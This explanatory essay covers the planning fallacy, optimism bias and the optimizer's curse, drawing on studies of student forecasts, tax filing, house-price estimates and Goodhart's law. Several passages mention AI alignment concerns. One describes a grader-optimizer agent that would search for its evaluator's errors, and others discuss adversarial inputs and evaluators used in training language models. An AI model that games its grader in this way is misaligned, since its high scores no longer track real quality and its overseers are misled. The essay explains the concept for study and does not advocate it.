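# The planning fallacy and optimism bias: do people exploit their own judgement when they evaluate their own plans?

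## What the planning fallacy is, and what it would mean to exploit one's own judgement

The planning fallacy is the tendency to expect one's own project to go as planned while knowing that most similar projects ran late. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named it in the late 1970s, and researchers have since looked for it in student theses, tax returns, holiday shopping, railways and chemical plants. *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994) describes an academic who carries home a briefcase full of work every Friday, intending to finish all of it. She knows she has never got past the first job or two on previous weekends, but she still thinks this weekend's pile is manageable.

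On Friday afternoon, the academic comes up with a plan for the weekend (referee reports on Saturday morning, the grant application after lunch, proofs on Sunday) and judges how well it would turn out. The plan generator is whatever process comes up with candidate plans, and the plan evaluator is whatever process judges them. These terms refer to jobs, not parts of the brain. One person may use the same memory and imagination for both jobs, while in a company the engineers may do one and the board the other, and a machine may use separate programs. The academic's evaluator clearly rates the weekend plan too highly. It is much less clear whether her generator contributed to this error, with the plan coming to mind because it was the sort she overrates.

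### A narrow and a broad meaning

The definition at the top is the narrow one. It is Buehler and colleagues' paraphrase of an idea they credit to Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 paper. Under this definition, a person makes a confident forecast about the task at hand while holding a pessimistic general belief about tasks of that kind. In a classroom survey by Buehler and colleagues, students reported that they had finished about two thirds of their earlier projects later than they expected, so they knew such projects usually ran late. When the researchers checked thesis forecasts against submission dates, they found that students had also finished their theses later than they forecast.

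Under this definition, the planner has to know how long similar projects have taken. A first-time novelist who has no idea how long novels take and expects to finish in six months is making a mistake, but it isn't the planning fallacy in the narrow sense.

The original text differs slightly. In *Intuitive Prediction*, a technical report that became the 1979 paper, Kahneman and Tversky (1977) observed that scientists and writers underestimate how long their projects will take, even after missing many of their own schedules. They argued that this happens because planners rely on what they called singular information and neglect distributional information. For the sales of a new novel, the singular information is what one knows about this author, style and plot, and the distributional information is what one knows about how novels sell.

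The inside view, as most writers now use the term, is a forecast built from the details of the case and a story of how it will unfold. The outside view is a forecast built from how similar cases turned out, and the reference class is the set of past cases the forecaster counts as similar. Kahneman and Tversky put the contrast as two questions: what are the particular difficulties in this problem, and how long do such projects usually last? The academic asks herself only the first. That may or may not explain her error, so it helps if the name of the error doesn't imply any one theory of its cause.

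In 2003 Kahneman and the management scholar Dan Lovallo broadened the term "planning fallacy" to mean the tendency to underestimate the time, costs and risks of a planned action and to overestimate its benefits. Bent Flyvbjerg, an Oxford professor who studies very large projects, calls this broader version the planning fallacy "writ large" and includes it among the ten biases in *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2021).

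The Channel Tunnel fits the broad sense well. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo, 2009) recounts that Eurotunnel told investors in 1987 that 10% would be a reasonable allowance for unforeseen construction costs. The cost was double the forecast in constant prices, and the revenue projections were as biased as the cost estimates.

The broad sense drops the requirement that forecasters know most similar projects overran. A table of cost overruns can show that forecasts were too optimistic without showing what the forecasters knew about earlier projects, or even whether they believed their own numbers. So evidence for the broad fallacy is not necessarily evidence for the narrow one. The two senses are not always cleanly separated in practice. Flyvbjerg and colleagues themselves give an intermediate definition, which adds costs to completion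 times but still requires knowing that most similar tasks overran.

### Neighbours of the planning fallacy

Optimism bias is the systematic tendency to expect better outcomes than the evidence warrants. Flyvbjerg ties the term to planned actions, but psychologists also apply it to unplanned events, such as falling ill. An academic with a plain optimism bias might believe that she usually gets through her weekend work, which the academic with the briefcase does not believe. Buehler and colleagues regard this as the distinctive feature of the planning fallacy, in which people are fairly pessimistic about how such tasks go in general and hopeful only about the specific task at hand.

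Kahneman and Tversky call people overconfident when the ranges they forecast are too narrow. If people give ranges that they are 98% sure contain the true value, the truth should fall outside them about 2% of the time. Kahneman and Tversky cite a review of such studies by Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, in which the truth typically fell outside more than 25% of the time. When Kahneman and Tversky asked people for the air distance between New Delhi and Peking, 28% of the ranges missed the true value. For London to Tel Aviv, a similar distance that their respondents knew more about, 15% did. People can be overconfident in this sense without being optimistic. Someone could be sure of finishing between two and three o'clock on Sunday, be wrong nearly every week, and be early as often as late.

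Weather forecasters are an exception. In studies that Kahneman and Tversky cite, Murphy and Winkler found that when forecasters give a range for the next day's temperature, the actual temperature falls outside it about as often as they expect. Kahneman and Tversky attribute this to forecasters making the same kind of prediction repeatedly and learning the result each time. This makes the academic's case more puzzling, because she too gets feedback, every Monday.

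The planning fallacy is an error in what people expect, unlike procrastination, which is something they do, but the two often occur together. *An Economic Model of the Planning Fallacy*, a theoretical economics paper, derives both from the assumptions that people enjoy looking forward to an easy task and that this pleasure outweighs the average loss from planning badly. In the model, people therefore underestimate the work and put it off.

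But procrastination and the planning fallacy can each occur without the other. The students surveyed by Buehler and colleagues said they finish about three quarters of their projects on the day of the deadline. A student who correctly predicted this would be procrastinating without misjudging the finish date, and a student who worked steadily from the start could still be badly wrong about when they would finish.

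A forecaster can also lie. Flyvbjerg uses the term strategic misrepresentation for deliberately distorting information to get something, usually approval or money. A liar's private forecast may be quite accurate. Flyvbjerg and colleagues attribute forecasting errors to delusion, deception or bad luck, and one late project isn't enough to tell which was the cause. But the planning fallacy doesn't seem to require lying. The academic with the briefcase has nobody to impress, and Kahneman and Tversky remark that people often underestimate time and cost even when they face a penalty for doing so.

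### Error, selection of errors and search for errors

When a planner sincerely overrates a plan, whether anyone is exploiting the planner's judgement depends a good deal on how the plan came to be chosen.

The planning fallacy may simply be an error by the evaluator. Kahneman and Tversky give the example of a building that will open on time only if the materials arrive, nobody strikes and the weather is good. Each mishap is unlikely, and people judge the whole schedule to be safe because each step looks safe. But with ten independent mishaps at a 5% chance each, the chance that at least one occurs is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. An evaluator who makes this error would overrate the schedule even if there were no others to choose from, regardless of who drew it up or what anyone hoped.

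Choosing between plans can select for errors even when the individual estimates are unbiased. Suppose a research group has ten ideas for its next project and guesses how long each would take, too low as often as too high. The group picks the idea that looks quickest. That idea is disproportionately likely to be one whose duration the group underestimated, so on average it will run late. This is an example of what decision analysts call the optimizer's curse, where the option with the highest estimated value is, on average, overestimated.

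James Smith and Robert Winkler, who introduced the term "optimizer's curse", give a simple example, which the online explainer *Optimizer's curse* reproduces. Three options are all worth exactly zero, and someone estimates each with random error that is symmetrical around the truth. The highest of the three estimates will be above zero seven times in eight. Choosing the option that looks best therefore usually means choosing an overrated one, even if no one is trying to find overrated options.

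Exploiting one's own evaluator is different again. It would mean searching for the evaluator's errors, knowingly or not. Suppose the academic has found over the years that an hour-by-hour timetable quiets her doubts on a Friday. The timetable does nothing for the work, but plans that include one feel sound to her, so she gradually comes to think of plans like that. The flaw in her evaluator has then shaped what her generator produces. Alignment researchers would call the timetabled plan an adversarial input, meaning a plan that gets a high rating by triggering a flaw in the evaluator rather than by being good. Habit and relief could lead her to such plans without her being aware of it.

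When one person exploits another's judgement, it is usually ordinary salesmanship or deceit, as when a project team learns that the funding board never asks about ground conditions and trims that part of the budget. It is stranger for people to exploit their own judgement, because the person who benefits from the high rating also has to live with the plan's results.

One way to separate the cases is to imagine repairing the evaluator. If the overrated plan was a plain error or resulted from a selection of errors, the generator would keep proposing the same plans, and only the ratings and the choice would change. If the generator was searching for the evaluator's errors, the proposals would change too, because the timetable would no longer raise a plan's rating.

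Researchers can't correct a person's judgement on demand, so they have to rely on cruder observations. The easiest thing to vary is the number of plans a person compares. If people are too optimistic because they choose plans they have overrated, the bias should grow as they compare more plans and disappear when they are given only one to rate. If they simply misjudge plans, the bias should appear in full even with one plan.

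The effect of authorship is harder to interpret. If strangers with the same information overrate a plan as much as its author does, the error can't depend on the author's generator having learned to exploit the author's evaluator. If only authors overrate their plans, exploitation could be the cause, but so could a simpler error that affects anyone with a vivid story of how the work will go, which authors have and strangers mostly lack. The findings so far are mixed. Observers in the study by Buehler and colleagues were not overoptimistic about other people's tasks, but *Crowds Believe in You* (2026) reports that online prediction markets, in which outsiders bet on what will happen, overestimate how often people achieve their goals.

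Neither the late building nor the research group's ten guesses involves desire, so an error that grows when people badly want the plan to work must have some other source. Psychologists call it motivated reasoning when the conclusion a person wants influences how they reason. Desire is a necessary clue that people are exploiting their own judgement, but not a sufficient one, because a wish could also bias the evaluator directly, making every plan look better without steering the generator towards plans that fool it.

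The strongest evidence would come from following the same person's plans, ratings and outcomes over many rounds, though this would also take the longest to collect. If the generator had learned what the evaluator rates highly, ratings should rise over time while results stay the same, and plans should grow more alike in exactly the features that the evaluator overrates. With the number of options held fixed, neither a selection of errors nor a plain error would produce this pattern.

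AI alignment researchers, who try to get AI systems to pursue what people intend, care about the planning fallacy because some proposed designs pair a generator with an evaluator, which they call a grader. A grader-optimizer, an agent whose main or only aim is a high output from that grader, would have a strong reason to search for the grader's errors. People plan with flawed evaluators every day and mostly get by, which suggests that an agent may not need a flawless one, unless the planning fallacy is a sign that people exploit their own evaluators too.

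## The view that planners neglect past cases

When Kahneman and Tversky named the planning fallacy, they proposed that it occurs because people forecast by imagining how the work will go, and so neglect what they know about earlier work. On this view, the academic with the briefcase has no false beliefs about her previous weekends, but she doesn't think about them on Friday because she is imagining how Saturday will go.

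Kahneman and Tversky begin by distinguishing singular information, which concerns the particular case, from distributional information, which concerns similar cases. A doctor estimating how long a patient will live should use both the patient's medical history and the survival statistics for similar patients. For some questions there are hardly any useful statistics, so the forecaster has to rely on the particulars. In 1977, they gave the examples of the demand for nuclear energy in 2000 and the date of a cure for leukaemia. But they argue that people rely mainly on the particulars even when statistics are available and the particulars are scanty and unreliable.

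Planning encourages people to neglect past cases. Someone planning a building thinks about its site, suppliers and crew, and adds up the steps to get the date it will open if nothing goes wrong. Sensible planners add some slack, but Kahneman and Tversky think it is rarely enough, because people start from the planned date and don't move far enough away from it. Someone who takes the outside view only needs to know how late similar buildings tend to be, and doesn't have to work out what will go wrong.

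If planners neglect past cases, the people who know a project best may be worse at predicting when it will finish than someone who knows much less. Kahneman and Tversky suggest that detailed knowledge of a case and intense involvement in it can both keep people from seeing that other cases are relevant. They also suspect that the wording of the question matters. If a manager asks engineers what a new product will cost, they will probably add up the costs of its components. If the manager asks by what percentage the product will exceed its budget, they may think about how far other products went over theirs.

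Kahneman and Tversky compare errors of judgement with visual illusions, which look just as convincing after one learns how they work. This would help explain why the academic is hopeful again by Friday despite getting bad news every Monday. Similarly, in laboratory studies by Hayes-Roth, cited by Buehler and colleagues, people who planned errands around an imaginary town kept overestimating how much they could fit in, despite repeated feedback that they were wrong.

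### The curriculum committee

Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) argue in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* that decision makers tend to treat each problem as unique. They illustrate this with a story about one of Kahneman's own projects, which the online post *Kahneman's planning anecdote* reproduces. In 1976 Kahneman was working with a team on a curriculum about judgement and decision-making for Israeli high schools. After about a year, he asked everyone to write down how many months the team would need to complete a draft for the Ministry of Education. The answers ranged from 18 to 30 months.

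He then asked a member of the team who was an expert in curriculum development to recall other teams that had started from scratch, and how long they had taken from the stage this team had reached. The expert, visibly uncomfortable, said that about 40% had given up, and that he couldn't think of any that had finished in less than seven years or more than ten. He couldn't think of any advantage this team had over the others either, and if anything thought it slightly below average in resources and potential. The team finished about eight years later.

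The expert already had the distributional information, but his own estimate was still as hopeful as everyone else's. In *Beware the 'inside view'*, Kahneman identifies him as Seymour Fox, then dean of education at the Hebrew University, and recalls that Fox had not connected the history of other teams with the forecast for this one until the question came up. The team had been extrapolating from the two chapters it had finished, which were easier than the rest and were written when commitment was probably at its peak. It had not allowed for the divorces, illnesses and bureaucratic problems that later delayed the book, and nobody could have listed these in advance.

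This is a single case, told years later by someone with a theory to illustrate, and Kahneman himself calls the accuracy of Fox's numbers a fluke. The events before he questioned Fox fit the theory well, but what followed fits it less well. The team had now heard the record and nobody disputed that it applied to them, yet they carried on as if they hadn't heard it. Kahneman and Lovallo attribute this to how demoralising the facts were, which explains the team's behaviour by what people can bear to believe, not by their forgetting to look at past cases. But carrying on doesn't show what the team expected, since some members may have privately believed Fox and kept working anyway.

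### What students expected and what they did

Buehler and colleagues tested whether individuals make the same mistake with their own real tasks. They telephoned 37 psychology students at the University of Waterloo who were in the last semester of their honours thesis. Each student gave a best guess of when they would submit, a date assuming everything went as well as possible, and a date assuming everything went as badly as possible. The course coordinator recorded when each thesis came in.

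| Forecast | Average days until submission | Students who finished by then |
|---|---|---|
| Everything goes well | 27.4 | 10.8% |
| Best guess | 33.9 | 29.7% |
| Everything goes badly | 48.6 | 48.7% |
| Actual submission | 55.5 | |

So more than half of the students missed the date they had given for the case where everything went badly. The averages also leave out four students who still hadn't finished two semesters later, which makes the delay look smaller than it was. (The gap between the average worst-case date and the average actual date was small enough to be chance.)

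The students' best guesses still had a correlation of 0.77 with their actual times, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line match, so students who expected to take longer tended to do so. They seem to have had a good idea of who would be slower than others, but not of how long everyone would take. This is roughly what one would expect of forecasters who have good singular information and neglect distributional information.

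A thesis is an unusual task, and the students may have wanted to sound competent on the telephone. In their next study, Buehler and colleagues asked 104 students to name a piece of school work and another job, such as fixing a bicycle, that they intended to finish within a week. On average, the students expected to finish the school work in 5.8 days but took 10.7, and expected to finish the other job in 5.0 days but took 9.2.

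The researchers told some of these students in advance that they would compare the forecasts with the results, and those students were just as optimistic as the others. If students had been giving optimistic dates to make a good impression, the warning should have made them more cautious. The students also seem to have believed their forecasts. On average they were 74% sure of meeting their dates for school work, but they met 37% of them. The finishing times are weaker evidence here than in the thesis study, because the researchers relied on the students' own reports.

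Sixty-two of the students had deadlines for their school work. On average, the work was due in 12.9 days, the students expected to finish it in 5.9, and they finished in 11.0. Their forecasts were only weakly correlated with the deadlines (0.23), but their actual finishing times were strongly correlated with them (0.82), so someone who knew only the due dates and students' usual habits might have predicted those times fairly well.

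### What people think about while they forecast

In their third study, Buehler and colleagues examined how people arrive at a predicted completion date. They recorded 78 students individually as they said every thought aloud while predicting when they would finish a school project. Research assistants then sorted the 247 remarks made by the 67 students whose recordings were audible.

On average, 71% of a student's remarks were about plans for doing the work. One student planned to go to their parents' place and type the assignment on the computer there. Another planned to start on Tuesday and finish on Wednesday. Deadlines made up 15% of remarks, past successes 6%, what might go wrong 3%, and past problems 1%. On average, the students were 84% sure they would finish by the dates they predicted, and 44% of them did.

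The best evidence for the cognitive account is that the students almost never mentioned past problems. When the researchers asked them afterwards, most could describe a similar project that had run late, so they did have such problems to remember.

These episodes may not have come up sooner partly because asking people when something will happen makes them think about the future. But Buehler and colleagues point out that even someone who does look back has to decide which past tasks are similar. A statistics report, a history essay and a group presentation differ in so many ways that a student may not see them as a track record.

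They also think people explain away past delays. Suppose the academic remembers that she got nothing done last weekend and blames a visit from her in-laws. That cause was external and temporary, and the in-laws are away this weekend, so the memory doesn't change her forecast. To test this, the researchers had the students from the think-aloud study explain one late project of their own and one of a friend's. Independent raters judged the students' reasons for their own lateness to be more temporary and more specific to the project than their reasons for the friend's. The raters also judged them more external, though that difference was weaker. Buehler and colleagues concede that the students chose which episodes to describe and may have picked delays that really were exceptional.

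Explaining a past delay away isn't quite the same as neglecting it, because the planner has to think about the delay and reinterpret it. Buehler and colleagues suggest that people are most inclined to do this when they dislike what the past implies. This explanation therefore involves what planners wish were true, unlike the explanation based on crowding out.

*Knowledge of Previous Tasks*, a psychology paper on duration forecasts, spells out an assumption behind this view, that people have the distributional information and typically ignore it. *Belief in optimism might be more problematic than actual optimism* summarises a rival view, that people do consult their memories but the memories are biased.

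### Whether the story causes the error

The think-aloud study shows that people who forecast too optimistically mostly think about their plans. The cognitive account makes the stronger claim that they are too optimistic because they think about their plans and not about the past. If so, students who mentioned the past should have forecast more accurately.

Buehler and colleagues looked for evidence that students who thought more about past experience were more likely to finish on time, and didn't find it. Past experience made up 12% of the remarks of students who finished on time and 5% of the remarks of those who didn't. That difference is in the direction the view predicts, but it could easily be due to chance. Thoughts about deadlines, other people and the student's own character didn't predict who would finish on time either.

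This is weaker evidence against the view than it seems. Buehler and colleagues note that only 7% of the remarks concerned the past, so there was very little variation from which to detect an effect. Most of those remarks were also about successes, and someone who recalls only the essays that went well has no reason to forecast a later date.

The shortage of remarks about past problems looks more like selective memory than plain neglect. Students in the researchers' classroom survey reported finishing most of their earlier projects late, so if those in the think-aloud study had been recalling past projects at random, they should have mentioned more delays than successes, but they mentioned far fewer. The evidence is thin, because it rests on about twenty remarks, and the coders counted a neutral comment about how long assignments usually take as a success.

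People's spoken thoughts may also be a poor guide to what influences their forecasts. In this study, students seldom mentioned deadlines, yet their forecasts followed the deadlines closely, with a correlation of 0.87. Past delays could also influence a forecast without being mentioned, so the recordings can't establish that the students' plans produced their forecasts. Testing that requires an experiment that changes what people think about. In one by Buehler and colleagues, students who were reminded of their past record remained as optimistic as before, and the bias disappeared only when they also had to connect that record to the task at hand.

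### Pessimistic stories that planners disregard

If planners go wrong because they imagine only an optimistic scenario, imagining a pessimistic one should help. Newby-Clark, Ross and colleagues (2000) tested this in five experiments, reported in *People Focus on Optimistic Scenarios and Disregard Pessimistic Scenarios*.

The researchers first asked students to write a best-case, worst-case or realistic story about finishing an assignment. The realistic stories closely resembled the best-case ones. Outside raters gave them 7.4 out of 10 for optimism, compared with 8.5 for the best-case stories and 2.7 for the worst-case ones. Realistic stories mentioned half a problem on average, and worst-case stories nearly six. The worst-case stories implied finishing about 18 hours after the deadline, but their writers still forecast finishing 1.4 days before it, much like the other students. On average,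 students in the experiment finished almost exactly at the deadline.

The students rated their worst cases as implausible, so perhaps they were right to ignore them. In the next experiment, the researchers asked for one story, then another in case the first didn't happen, then a third, without asking for pessimism. The later stories contained more problems, but only the date from the first story helped to predict the student's final forecast. Among students whose finishing times the researchers could obtain, the final forecasts averaged 1.8 days before the deadline. The third stories, which the students found least plausible, implied an average of 0.94 days, close to the actual average of 0.98 days. In a further experiment, writing the worst case before the best case didn't help either.

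The researchers then asked students to write stories about filing their tax returns, which were to be optimistic or pessimistic, and plausible or implausible. Students who wrote a plausible optimistic story expected to file 19.5 days before the deadline, compared with 11.9 days for those who wrote an implausible one. For pessimistic stories, plausibility made no detectable difference (14.0 and 15.8 days). But strangers who read the same stories predicted that the writers would file 21.6 days before the deadline for optimistic stories and 6.4 days before it for pessimistic ones. Newby-Clark and colleagues conclude that planners disregard pessimistic stories because they want to finish early, a wish strangers don't share.

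These results are a serious problem for the simplest version of the cognitive account. The students had a pessimistic story in mind, having written it minutes before, and it did not change their forecasts. But the motivational conclusion doesn't quite follow. A student who writes a pessimistic story on request learns nothing new about her taxes and still has whatever plan she had before, while the stranger has little besides the story. Newby-Clark and colleagues acknowledge this difference in information but reply that everyone knows the steps of a tax return. The stranger does know the steps, but not which weekend the student has set aside for them.

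The students may also have believed that they could get around any obstacle, for instance by borrowing a friend's computer if their own broke down. That belief could be mistaken without being wishful. It is harder to explain why plausibility mattered only for the optimistic stories, though that result was borderline and came from about 25 students per group.

A defender of the cognitive account could say that only the story the planner intends to carry out matters for the forecast. *Crowds Believe in You* describes the error as giving a lot of weight to current intentions and little to the factors that decide whether people will act on them. Nobody intends the worst case, so it stays hypothetical however vividly they describe it. This revision seems reasonable, but it drops the idea that bringing any other story to mind should be enough to change the forecast.

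### What the account implies about the evaluator

On the cognitive account, the academic's evaluator goes wrong because its only evidence is the plan her generator produced. Her timetable covers the referee reports, the grant application and the proofs, but not unscheduled events such as a burst pipe on Saturday morning. A plan sets out the steps to finishing the work, so it naturally describes success. The generator is therefore working properly when it produces such a plan, and the error occurs when she treats the plan as a forecast.

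This can happen even when nobody is searching for the evaluator's errors or wants a particular answer. The strangers in the tax experiment had no stake in when the returns were filed, but the optimistic stories still misled them. Where the researchers knew the real filing dates, readers of these stories had guessed on average that the writers would file 20.4 days before the deadline, while the writers filed an average of 10.9 days before it. Readers of pessimistic stories erred in the other direction. Both kinds of story misled readers, and planners mostly tell themselves optimistic ones.

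The account also predicts that if the academic started reading her record every Friday, she would rate the timetable lower and perhaps take fewer papers home. She would still make timetables, because she would need to know what to do on Saturday.

The error also does not depend on having several plans to choose from. The thesis students each had one thesis to finish, and nobody asked them to choose among schedules, though they may have compared a few in their heads.

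## The view that picking the best-looking plan is enough to overrate it

The students each had only one thesis to plan, but planners often have several options. A research group might pick one of ten ideas, or a family one of several builders. Some decision analysts and economists argue that picking the option that looks best is enough to make people overrate it, even if they judge every option without bias and don't care which one they choose.

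In 1984 the organisation theorists J. Richard Harrison and James March wrote about postdecision surprise, the difference between what people expect of the option they choose and what they get. Smith and Winkler borrowed the term in their 2006 paper *The Optimizer's Curse*. Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse* (2019) reproduce its central pages and add a short proof of the curse.

### Why the chosen plan disappoints

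Smith and Winkler's simplest example has two equally good options. Suppose, similarly, that two builders would each take 20 weeks to extend a house. The family's estimate for each builder is equally likely to be 18 weeks or 22, so it is right on average. The family hires whichever builder seems faster. In three of the four equally likely pairs of estimates (18 and 18, 18 and 22, 22 and 18, 22 and 22), it hires a builder it expects to take 18 weeks. The family therefore expects to wait 19 weeks on average, but the work takes 20.

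The general argument allows any number of plans, and the plans can differ in quality. Each plan has a true value, by which Smith and Winkler mean the value that an analyst with unlimited time and money would arrive at. The planner's estimate is the true value plus an error that averages zero. Call the plan that looks best L, and the plan that really is best B (they may be the same plan). Then:

estimate of L − value of L ≥ estimate of L − value of B ≥ estimate of B − value of B

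The first step holds because B is worth at least as much as L, and the second because L looks at least as good as B. The left side is the planner's disappointment, and the right side is the error in the estimate of B. That error averages zero because the true values alone determine which plan is B. So the disappointment averages at least zero, and more than zero whenever there is some chance that the errors make another plan look better than B.

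The size of the disappointment depends on how many plans there are and how much they differ. When the plans are equally good and the errors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), the average disappointment is 0.85 standard deviations of the error with three plans and 1.54 with ten. This is the worst case, because no plan is better than the others. If three plans have true values one standard deviation apart, the planner picks the best one 73% of the time and the average disappointment falls to 0.54. At two standard deviations apart, it is 0.21. The 2006 paper gave 0.22 and 0.05 for these two cases, which overstated how quickly the disappointment shrinks as the plans differ more. *Correction to “The Optimizer’s Curse”* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) traced the incorrect figures to a mistake in the simulation.

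Errors that affect all the plans equally don't produce the curse. Suppose the family's only uncertainty is how wet the ground is, so that its estimates for the two builders are either both 18 weeks or both 22. Choosing the lower estimate then makes no difference, and the family expects 20 weeks on average, which is correct. Smith and Winkler think estimates in real decisions often share some of their errors. For example, the estimates for different ways of developing an oil field may all rely on the same guess about how much oil is there.

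### What a wider search gains

The research group can choose well and still be disappointed. Suppose the lengths of its possible projects have a standard deviation of one month, the errors in its guesses do too, and both are normal and independent. The variances add up to 2, so the guesses have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.4 months. The shortest of ten guesses is on average 1.54 standard deviations, or 2.2 months, below the mean. Half of the variance in the guesses comes from real differences between projects and half from error, so on average the group expects to save 2.2 months compared with an average project but saves only 1.1.

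| Projects compared | Months the group expects to save | Months it saves | Disappointment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 |

So the group becomes more overoptimistic as it considers more projects, but it also ends up with a better one. The gains slow down, since going from ten projects to a thousand only doubles them. The guesses also become less useful for telling the top projects apart. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) show that when values and errors are normally distributed, the correlation between estimate and true value approaches zero as the options are narrowed to those with the highest estimates, even though the average true value of those options keeps rising. They call this a benign form of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure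 once it becomes a target.

The benign result depends on very large errors being extremely rare, as they are under a normal distribution. Suppose that in one project out of every thousand the group forgets a whole phase of the work and underestimates the length by 20 months, and that it overestimates by 20 months equally often, so its errors still average zero. If it compares ten projects, there is only about a 1% chance that it has made the large underestimate in any of them. If it compares 10,000, it will have made that error in about ten, and one of those ten will look best. The chosen project is then only about as good as the best of ten ordinary projects. It saves roughly 1.1 months, whereas a search of that size would have saved 2.7 without the large errors.

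Errors are heavy-tailed when they have no upper limit and extreme values are much more common than under a normal distribution. When the sum of two independent heavy-tailed quantities is huge, it is usually because one of them is huge, rather than both being fairly large. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) considered a planner who accepts only plans whose estimates are above some threshold. If the errors are heavy-tailed and the true values have sufficiently lighter tails, then as the threshold rises, the average true value of the accepted plans falls back to the average for all plans, so the planner might as well have picked at random. If the errors are light-tailed and true value has no upper limit, the average true value of the accepted plans keeps rising with the threshold.

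Both results assume that a plan's error is independent of its true value, which Kwa and colleagues doubt is true in practice. For example, leaving out the ground survey makes a building plan look quicker and may well make it go worse. Majka and El-Mhamdi give an example in which the worst options tend to be the most overrated, and the average true value of the accepted options falls towards the lowest possible value. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) reports that when errors follow a power law, a common heavy-tailed pattern, the estimate can become negatively correlated with the goal.

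These proofs don't show whether people's errors about their own plans are heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues studied how companies train language models, and the automated evaluators they tested seemed to be light-tailed. But someone comparing five weekend plans will rarely come across a one-in-a-thousand error. Heavy tails matter more for a planner that searches millions of options, which is partly why AI alignment researchers took up the optimizer's curse.

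### Correcting for the curse

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate with some scepticism. The planner starts with a prior, a belief about how good plans of this kind usually are and how much they vary, and moves each estimate towards the prior mean. With normal values and errors, the formula is:

corrected estimate = prior mean + (variance of true values ÷ total variance of estimates) × (estimate − prior mean)

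For the research group this ratio is 1 ÷ 2, so it should halve its estimate of 2.2 months saved to 1.1 months, which is what it saves on average. The corrected figure is the average true value of all projects with that estimate, so it stays correct no matter how many projects the group chose from.

If all the estimates are equally reliable, the correction leaves their order unchanged, so one can follow the advice that the management researcher Daniel Feiler gives in *Curb Your Enthusiasm*, an article from Tuck, the business school where he works: "Pick the one that looks best, then curb your expectations for it." But if some estimates are less reliable than others, the choice may change. Suppose one project is estimated to save three months, with an error variance of 1, and another four months, with an error variance of 3. The group should multiply the first figure by a half and the second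 by a quarter, which gives 1.5 months and 1 month, so the project with the lower original estimate is the better choice. Smith and Winkler therefore recommend ranking options by their corrected estimates, as quoted in the online essay *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

The prior mean is close to what Kahneman and Tversky wanted planners to get from the outside view. A planner who ignores past projects has no average to adjust the estimate towards, so neglecting past cases and failing to correct for the optimizer's curse can be the same mistake. On this view, though, neglecting past cases leads planners to overrate a plan only when they pick it from several because it looks best. Someone who ignored past cases but had only one plan to judge would still be right on average, as long as the errors averaged zero.

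Ben-Haim asks where the planner gets these distributions. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019), a blog post on Smith and Winkler's paper, warns that if the planner assumes the wrong prior, the corrected estimates are no longer guaranteed to be unbiased. The planner then chooses among the plans by their corrected estimates, which favours those whose estimates are still too high.

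Suppose the research group considers ten familiar projects and ten unfamiliar ones. It halves every promised saving because it believes the error variance is always 1, but the variance is 9 for the unfamiliar projects. The most promising familiar project looks 2.2 months shorter than average, which the group correctly halves to 1.1. The most promising unfamiliar project looks 4.9 months shorter, which the group halves to 2.4. That project saves only about half a month, so the group should have divided by ten. As a result, the group will usually choose an unfamiliar project, believe it has been sceptical enough, and do worse than if it had never considered unfamiliar projects.

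Statisticians have ways to reduce this problem. Smith and Winkler also used a hierarchical analysis, which bases the prior partly on the estimates themselves. In the blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a statistician recalls publishing much the same approach a year after them. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) presents a method for analysing experiments. The method moves some results further towards the mean than others and depends less on choosing exactly the right prior.

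Another approach is to choose with one set of data and estimate with another, since errors in the second set did not influence the choice. Statisticians call a version of this cross-fitting. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which compares several corrections, reports that cross-fitting works best when the options are similar, which is when the curse is strongest. People planning one project rarely have data to split, but they can ask someone else for a fresh estimate of the plan they have chosen.

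A planner can also misjudge what needs correcting from a record of past projects. *Naive calibration* (2026), a theoretical economics paper, points out that a consistent gap between estimates and outcomes may come from selection rather than biased estimates. If a company's files contain only the projects it chose, their average overrun will be too large a correction for a project it had to do anyway, and may be too small for one chosen over unusually many alternatives.

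### Whether people correct for it

The curse affects only people who take their estimates at face value. *Good Choice, Bad Judgment*, by Jordan Tong, Feiler and Anastasia Ivantsova, reports four studies with students and managers that tested whether people do this. In one study, participants looked at listing sheets for recently sold houses, picked the house they thought had sold for the most, and estimated its price. They overestimated the price of the house they picked, compared with their estimates for single houses assigned to them at random.

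In a further experiment, participants overestimated the houses they would later choose before they had chosen them, so a wish to feel better about a choice already made can't explain the overestimates. The overestimates were also larger when there were more options, when the options were closer in true value and when people were less certain about them, as Smith and Winkler's mathematics predicts.

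*From Noise to Bias* reports similar results from five experiments on forecasting demand for new products. People's forecasts were unbiased for products they considered one at a time, but too high for the products they chose to launch. They overestimated their chosen products more when the information was more complicated, even when it was statistically equivalent to the simpler version. Getting a second, independent forecast for the chosen product substantially reduced this overestimation, although the second forecaster had the same information. Under some conditions, people could earn more by launching a product at random, because those who chose for themselves then produced too much of it.

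These experiments show that selection can make ordinary people overoptimistic even without wishful thinking. But the experiments were about house prices and product demand, and nobody in them was forecasting their own work, so they don't show how much of the planning fallacy comes from selection.

### Honest disagreement

In *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)* (2004), the economist Eric Van den Steen showed that choosing between actions can make even fully rational people look overoptimistic. In his model, people start with different beliefs about which actions are likely to succeed, and each person takes the one they think is most likely to succeed. They are therefore more likely to take an action whose chances they overestimate than one whose chances they underestimate.

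Suppose Anna and Ben are both applying for grants, and each can write a safe proposal or a bold one. Both kinds succeed half the time. Anna thinks safe proposals succeed 60% of the time and bold ones 40%, and Ben thinks the reverse. Neither is optimistic overall, since each person's two estimates average 50%, and Anna's and Ben's estimates for each kind of proposal also average 50%. But each writes the kind they think is more likely to succeed, so both expect a 60% chance of success. Each also thinks the other has only a 40% chance and is overoptimistic.

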